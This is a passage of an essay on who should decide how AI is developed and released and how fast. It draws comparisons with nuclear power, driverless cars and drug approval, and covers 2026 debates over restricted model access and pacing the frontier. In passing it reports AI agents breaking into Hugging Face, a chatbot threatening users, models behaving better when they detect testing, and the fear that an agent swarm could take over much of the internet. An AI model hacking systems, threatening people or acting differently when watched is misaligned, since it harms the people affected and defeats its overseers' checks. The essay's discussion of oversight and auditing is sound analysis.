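The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 only partly met these conditions. Users knew they were trying something new, and they have influenced it since. For example, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in response to their protests. But no democratic body approved the launch, and although users could close their accounts, teachers whose pupils handed in machine-written essays had no way to opt out.

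Several other conditions concern harm. Developers should learn from public use only what they can't reasonably learn another way. They should also contain the risks, increase the scale deliberately and compensate people for damage they can't reverse. Staged release fits some of these conditions better than an all-at-once launch does. But the first condition favours proof before release, because it rules out learning from the public what a laboratory test could have revealed.

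Closed development can fail to meet the same conditions. Hugging Face didn't know that OpenAI was running an experiment that might reach its computers, and couldn't withdraw from it. A project that never releases anything still needs permission if its accidents can hurt outsiders.

Driverless cars come closer to having permission, because public bodies decide whether they may operate. But people disagree about which public should decide. In 2023, California's utilities commission allowed robotaxis to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials. The commissioners answered to the state, whose governor appoints them, but most of the people sharing the streets with the cars lived in the city.

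### Nuclear power's narrow circle

Civilian nuclear power in the United States developed under an arrangement much like the one critics of centralised AI fear. In 1946 Congress gave control of the technology to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and left the commission to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. A committee of 18 senators and representatives, most of them keen supporters of nuclear power, supervised the commission's work.

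This group and the companies around it settled on a reactor design early. The US Navy had developed reactors cooled by ordinary water because they were compact enough for submarines, and the first full-scale American power station, opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used the same kind. The commission also paid for work on other designs, but the manufacturers knew this one. From 1963 they took many orders for large versions at fixed prices and lost a great deal of money on them.

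The reactors grew in size faster than anyone could learn from them. Dresden in Illinois, which opened in 1960, produced about 200 megawatts of electricity. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat output. In the new reactors this was about 200 megawatts, which matched Dresden's electrical output. Engineers could no longer be confident that the building would contain a melted core, so safety came to depend on emergency pumps and pipes that nobody had tested at that scale.

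The commission's two jobs conflicted. A study it published in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress limited total compensation for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of that damage, so bystanders would have borne most of the loss. Experts updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and got worse results, which the commission didn't make public until 1973. Hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own specialists doubted the emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory job to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

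In *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* (1989), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse argued that a small group of enthusiasts had produced a technology that the public later rejected. If sceptical scientists, safety campaigners and local governments had taken part in the 1950s, they might have pressed for smaller or more error-tolerant reactors and a slower increase in size. By the time outsiders joined the debate in the 1970s, they could do little but accept or reject large water-cooled reactors.

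The public's refusal is only part of the explanation for nuclear power's decline, and perhaps not the larger part. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973 it grew less than half as fast. Utilities found that they had ordered more power stations than they needed, and they cancelled coal plants too. Interest rates also rose, construction ran late and costs soared. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict nuclear power, which suggests that public opposition was limited.

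These explanations overlap with Morone and Woodhouse's, because some of the extra cost came from redesigning half-built plants when regulators discovered problems that experience with smaller plants might have revealed. Local refusal did sometimes end a project. The Shoreham station on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially, largely because the county and state governments would not take part in plans to evacuate the area. Austria finished a reactor but never started it, because just over half of voters rejected switching it on in a 1978 referendum.

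France is a difficult case for the theory because a closed decision there didn't lead to a refusal. In 1974 its government committed the country to a huge programme of water-cooled reactors without a vote in parliament, and France has since got around 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The programme's success doesn't make the decision democratic, because the French tolerated a choice they'd had no chance to make.

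American nuclear power was centralised at the start, but it wasn't closed for long. Its promoters put large reactors into commercial service before they had much experience with medium-sized ones. This history supports involving critics while the design can still change, but not selling the product early.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a reasonable case for limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026. It feared that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, 2026) and wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic later explained that an attack on any one of its partners could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Those are roughly the partners one would choose to protect as many people as possible through very few users.

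A short list is also easier to guard. If each organisation has a one-in-100 chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The true chance per organisation is unknown, but the intruders on the first day suggest it may not be small.

The strongest criticism came from two security experts who approved of the caution, Bruce Schneier and David Lie. Their *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called the decision to restrict the model evidence of Anthropic's seriousness, but objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, to the detriment of people who had no say. Outsiders couldn't check the decision because Anthropic had published the model's successes without its rate of false alarms. Contractors had agreed with 89% of the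 model's severity ratings in 198 cases, but that doesn't show how often it reported flaws that weren't there. A security company had also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models, so the restriction may have given defenders less time than it seemed to.

Schneier and Lie also thought the list left gaps. Large technology firms maintain the software that the model handles best. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks run on more obscure code, where an attacker who understood the field could use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Fifty companies can't supply expertise in all these fields. Anthropic partly addressed this in June by adding about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society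 researchers, but didn't ask for general release.

European officials complained about being left out. All 12 companies that Anthropic named as its main partners were American, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and Anthropic didn't name the other 40 or so organisations. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that POLITICO asked, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model, though Britain's AI Security Institute had. Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the exclusion could leave Europe more exposed to attacks and more dependent on American suppliers. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to a model of its own, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access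 to new model*. Public authorities' ability to examine a dangerous model thus depended on the commercial strategy of the company that made it.

European law provided limited oversight, because much of it applies when a company puts a product on the market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for models still in research and testing. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons may therefore face less public oversight than one that sells it to everybody.

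The American government did assert control, and the result wasn't much more democratic. In April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model. The White House objected on security grounds, but some officials also worried that more users would leave too little computing power for the government's own use of the model, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The administration was also fighting the company in court over military uses of its AI. It was therefore the company's overseer, customer and opponent at once, a worse conflict of roles than the Atomic Energy Commission had with its two jobs.

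In June a US export order shut off the newer versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). A week later the US government let some American companies use the model again (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, after more than three months of negotiation, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

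American voters could in principle punish their government for these choices, but Europeans could not, even though their hospitals run much of the same software. Elected control of a closed project gives a say only to that government's voters, and in this case it made access harder for a public agency that answers to other voters.

The selection has since become more open. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in October the company replaced the handpicked list with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. The public also loses less than it did in April, because it can now use a safeguarded version of the same model. On one test of scientific research, the public Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted version 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most people give up very little under this arrangement, but the company still writes the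 entry rules and judges the applications.

### Arrangements between the two poles

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) turns this sort of practice into a general rule that access should narrow as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use deliberately limited models, even anonymously. Researchers would register to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for vetted purposes. Harmless systems would not be restricted just because others are dangerous. But somebody has to sort the models and vet the organisations, and if the developer does both, the tiers don't reduce its power.

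One way to check the developer is to put outsiders inside the company. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants full-time, and they can go almost anywhere unannounced. It reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator placed inside an AI laboratory on similar terms could watch training and internal testing.

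Inspectors of this kind are only as effective as the agency behind them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors, but the NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection by several weeks, and the agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had taken the owner's costs into account in that decision. An evaluator at an AI company who can't publish findings or call in someone with the power to stop a training run will have less effect than the inspectors at Davis-Besse did.

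Auditors are known to be less reliable when the company they check pays them. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed the company's true condition. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can be fixed. Factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just under the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) had auditors chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

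Randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Measurement would be harder than it is for smoke, because some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Auditors also need a right of access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-known public tester of AI, was among the first outside the United States to examine the original Mythos but didn't get Mythos 5.1, according to a source quoted by Business Standard. A public auditor is poorly placed to report findings a company dislikes if the company can exclude it from the next round of testing.

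Inspectors and auditors can't decide for the public how much risk is acceptable. Seger and colleagues list acceptable risk thresholds among the questions that democratic discussion might help settle. They distinguish open consultations, which attract people who already care about the subject, from assemblies whose members are chosen by lot to resemble the population. Assembly members hear from experts, question them and deliberate before voting. They would have more time and information than survey respondents to consider, for example, how many years of delay a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth.

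AI companies have tried versions of this. Meta has run a nearly worldwide deliberation on some of its policies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed less social bias on one test. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's research arm showed that democratic input works, and that its product arm then ignored the evidence. Anthropic explains its rules for Claude at length, but the paper argues that explaining a decision does not give anyone the authority to make it.

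The results of citizens' assemblies have depended on what governments did with their recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population spent five weekends on the law against abortion and recommended a much more liberal one than most politicians had expected. The government put the central question to a binding referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to change the constitution. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An AI company that convenes an assembly is as free as Macron was to disregard its proposals, unless the company gives up that right.

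## Whether closed development is too slow

Critics of closed development often say it is too slow. They may mean that the public gets the benefits late, that developers learn late what is wrong with a product, or that a less careful rival releases one first. A project can be slow in one of these ways but not the others, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

### The cost of waiting for better driverless cars

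Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, tried to count the lives lost by waiting for better driverless cars. They compared a policy that lets companies sell the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that make companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model through 500 possible futures, and in the long term waiting never led to fewer deaths. In some futures it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

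| | Sold when 10% safer | Sold when 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars, and these cars' share of miles driven grows steadily. Selling them early would then save about 840,000 lives by 2070 and selling them late about 430,000, nearly the same ratio as in RAND's figures. But if the cars sold in 2020 stayed only 10% safer, they would save about 96,000 lives, and waiting would save more than four times as many. The case for selling early therefore depends on the cars getting much better within about 15 years.

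Kalra and Groves expected this because the software learns from driving on varied roads, and cars on general sale cover far more miles than a test fleet. If closed testing could make the cars 90% safer by 2035 anyway, and sales began then, the rough calculation gives about 580,000 lives saved. Waiting would still mean some 260,000 more deaths, because people take decades to replace their cars, but that is well below 410,000.

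Waymo has since shown that a company can make its cars much safer than human drivers with only a few thousand taxis, so a regulator could apparently have required much more than a 10% improvement without waiting until 2040. The regulator also couldn't have checked for a 10% improvement, because one that small takes too many miles to demonstrate.

Kalra didn't recommend starting at 10%. She thought the right point was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect, and she feared that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Her fear looks reasonable after what happened to Cruise, which never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

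### How the law stages the release of a medicine

Medicines are a better test than driverless cars, because American law has made drug companies wait for decades and researchers have counted some of the results. A company usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | Typical number of people | What the company wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | What dose people can tolerate |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its short-term side effects |
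| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it beats a placebo or an existing treatment, and its commoner side effects |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Rare and slow harms |

In the early stages, doctors closely watch the volunteers, and phase III trials usually have a comparison group. After approval, the regulator relies largely on post-market surveillance, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms. The regulator can then add a warning to the label or get the drug withdrawn.

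People who argue for making companies wait before releasing a product usually cite thalidomide. The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs.

At the time, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who handled the thalidomide application, kept objecting. At first she thought the evidence of safety was poor. She then asked about reports of nerve damage, and later about the drug's effects during pregnancy. The company was still waiting for approval when news came from Germany linking the drug to birth defects. It had already given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in loosely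 run trials, and investigators later identified 17 American children harmed by the drug.

But doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the birth defects in their patients, so Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly because other countries had used the drug first. If every regulator had waited, researchers would have had to find the harm in the laboratory. That was possible but not certain, since later experiments produced the defects readily in rabbits but hardly at all in rats.

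In 1962 Congress ended automatic drug approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Economists and doctors soon began to measure the downsides of these changes.

### The drug lag

In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Britain required less evidence before a drug went on sale and relied more on doctors' reports afterwards. Also in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law.

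The law wasn't the only cause, because drug research became less productive in Britain too. Henry Grabowski and two other economists estimated in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without stricter rules, those rules roughly halved it again.

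Wardell also estimated that the heart drug practolol could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s because they had damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others. Similar drugs without these side effects later became standard treatment for heart patients. So the slow American system probably led to many deaths by delaying this kind of drug, but it also protected Americans from practolol's side effects.

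People who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it would have saved them, so they seldom complain about the delay, but AIDS patients in the 1980s did. In a trial of the drug AZT, 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The investigators stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved AZT in March 1987 after less than four months of review. Activists still thought the agency was far too slow with other drugs, and in 1988 they surrounded its headquarters in protest. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on early signs of benefit and confirm the benefit later.

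In the same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. The agency's typical review time roughly halved within a decade, and it began to approve most new drugs before its European counterpart. Much of the earlier delay had evidently come from a shortage of staff, which a government can fix without lowering the standard of proof.

### What trials miss

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, new safety problems had emerged in 71 of them (32%). There were 123 in total: three withdrawals, 61 new warnings of the most serious kind and 59 public safety alerts. Half of the affected drugs had been on sale for more than four years before their first problem emerged.

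A third of the drugs had a safety event after approval, but only three left the market. The trials had let through few drugs that patients were better off without, but they had missed risks that doctors needed to know about in many of the others. Drugs given accelerated approval had about twice the rate of safety events of other drugs.

A company typically needs about eight years to take a drug from its first human trial to approval. If the drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, each year of waiting means 5,000 deaths it could have prevented. But roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, mostly because they don't work well enough or do too much harm. Selling all ten from the start would get the good one to patients sooner, but neither they nor their doctors could tell it apart from the other nine. For this reason, requiring staged trials by law seems justified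 for most drugs, though least so for patients who will die before the trial ends.

### Whether holding back makes the change more sudden

Advocates of staged release also argue that a closed project makes the eventual release more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory's models double in ability every year. The public has to adapt to one doubling at a time if the laboratory releases each model, but to an eightfold increase at once if it releases nothing for three years.

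This assumes that the research continues in private. If the laboratory slows its research too, the jump is smaller, but computer chips would keep getting cheaper, and the first company to resume could take a larger step than usual.

There isn't much evidence either way. The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a technology arriving suddenly, since most governments learned of it from the destruction of Hiroshima. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years later. Even the longest delays between training and releasing AI models have been short. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back until March 2023 with no obvious ill effects, but the public was already gaining experience with ChatGPT during the last few months of that wait.

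The usual reply is that developers can learn from closed trials and selected users. The painkiller Vioxx strongly supports this. Merck sold it from 1999 to 2004, and about 20 million Americans took it. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are so common that a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. A trial in 2000 had shown signs of the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug after another trial, of about 2,600 people, compared it with a placebo. Doctors learned less from five years of sales to millions of people than from that trial, because the sales had no comparison group.

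A trial is a poor way to learn how a whole society will adapt. Lending a chatbot to 50 security companies would not have revealed what happens to homework when every pupil has one, or how people learn to distrust a familiar voice on the telephone. Altman used to offer this as a reason to release early. But after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around each new level of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People need contact with a technology to adapt to it, but they also need time before the next version, and eleven weeks is a short time to adapt.

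### Less careful rivals

Anthropic trained its first Claude chatbot in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Google also had a capable chatbot that it was reluctant to release. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. By February 2023 Google had announced a competitor, and Microsoft had added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. The Bing chatbot sent threatening messages to some users. Anthropic released Claude in March.

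This history supports both sides. Two cautious companies held back, but gained only a delay of perhaps half a year and lost the lead to a bolder rival. However, the race that followed began with a public release. Someone else might have launched a popular chatbot a year later, but Google's reaction is hard to explain without ChatGPT. A company that releases early because it expects its rivals to do so anyway may contribute to their decision to release early.

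Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can lead its competitors to adopt safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts the best recruits. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two laboratories might each prefer that both slow down. But if one slows alone, it loses customers and the world gets its rival's model anyway. If its rival slows, it can gain by speeding up. So each speeds up whatever it expects the other to do. OpenAI still values competition, which it thinks drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

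People can also be wrong about how close a rival is. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had largely given up on building one in 1942. Allied investigators knew by the end of 1944 that there was no German bomb, but the project continued. The fear of a rival had some basis, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it was premature and about the wrong country.

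The atomic bomb also shows that competition is a reason to build quickly, not to release to the public, since the Manhattan Project was a race with no customers. The two are harder to separate for an AI company because sales pay for the next model. Even so, AI companies appear able to withstand short delays, though nobody has yet tried a delay of years. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 and still had a new flagship on sale by mid-November.

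### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

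In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), state legislators who had written American AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework.

About a week later, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian countries.

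Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the simple ones of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study these behaviors directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". This argument supports developing capable models but doesn't require releasing them to customers, since researchers can study unreleased models.

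According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei would use the time to fix weak monitoring and containment, align models with what people intend, learn to see what happens inside them, and test them better. He also suggested safety checkpoints at set capability thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would not let China overtake in the meantime and supports keeping advanced chips from it.

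Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response was that Amodei was using a "Cold War playbook". Some readers suspected a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. The suspicion is fair, but a company that wanted only to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer to grow more slowly.

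On 30 November both companies went further. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman wanted the laboratories to agree on limits, though he admitted that limits were "not a natural position" for him, while Amodei wanted a law letting public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. Amodei also recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which is the most concrete account so far of what a delay has achieved.

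If a company releases a new flagship model every eleven weeks, a 14-day wait takes up less than a fifth of the time between releases. A 90-day wait would be longer than the time between releases, so no model could help build its immediate successor.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost laughable. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

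In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed, they would want research to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

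### What a year of delay is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI, argues that delay also kills people. In response to the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, he says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ageing and disease. He thinks superintelligence might cure both.

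Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and finds that superintelligence is often worth even a high chance of catastrophe. When he gives extra weight to the worst off, he favors developing it sooner. In many versions of his model, however, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

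A much simpler sum than his shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, m the share of people who die of other causes in a year, and d the amount by which a year's delay reduces p. Someone alive today has a chance of 1 − p of enjoying a good outcome now, or (1 − m)(1 − p + d) after a year's wait. Waiting is the better bet if

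d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m).

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If p is 20%, a year's delay is worth it for the average person if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would want a reduction of more than four percentage points, so older and younger people could reasonably disagree about the same delay.

If Amodei is right that a delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, it easily passes this test, even though the calculation ignores everyone not yet born. To pass, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 14%, which Lifland would presumably think likely if the time were well spent. But a delay can raise the risk if it lets a less careful rival catch up, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

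Counting future generations would favour more caution, since they would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a few years' delay. Bostrom deliberately left them out, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with his warning that a final judgement would depend on other important factors too. He also appears to have replied in the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people. These caveats didn't satisfy Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* called the paper an argument for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.
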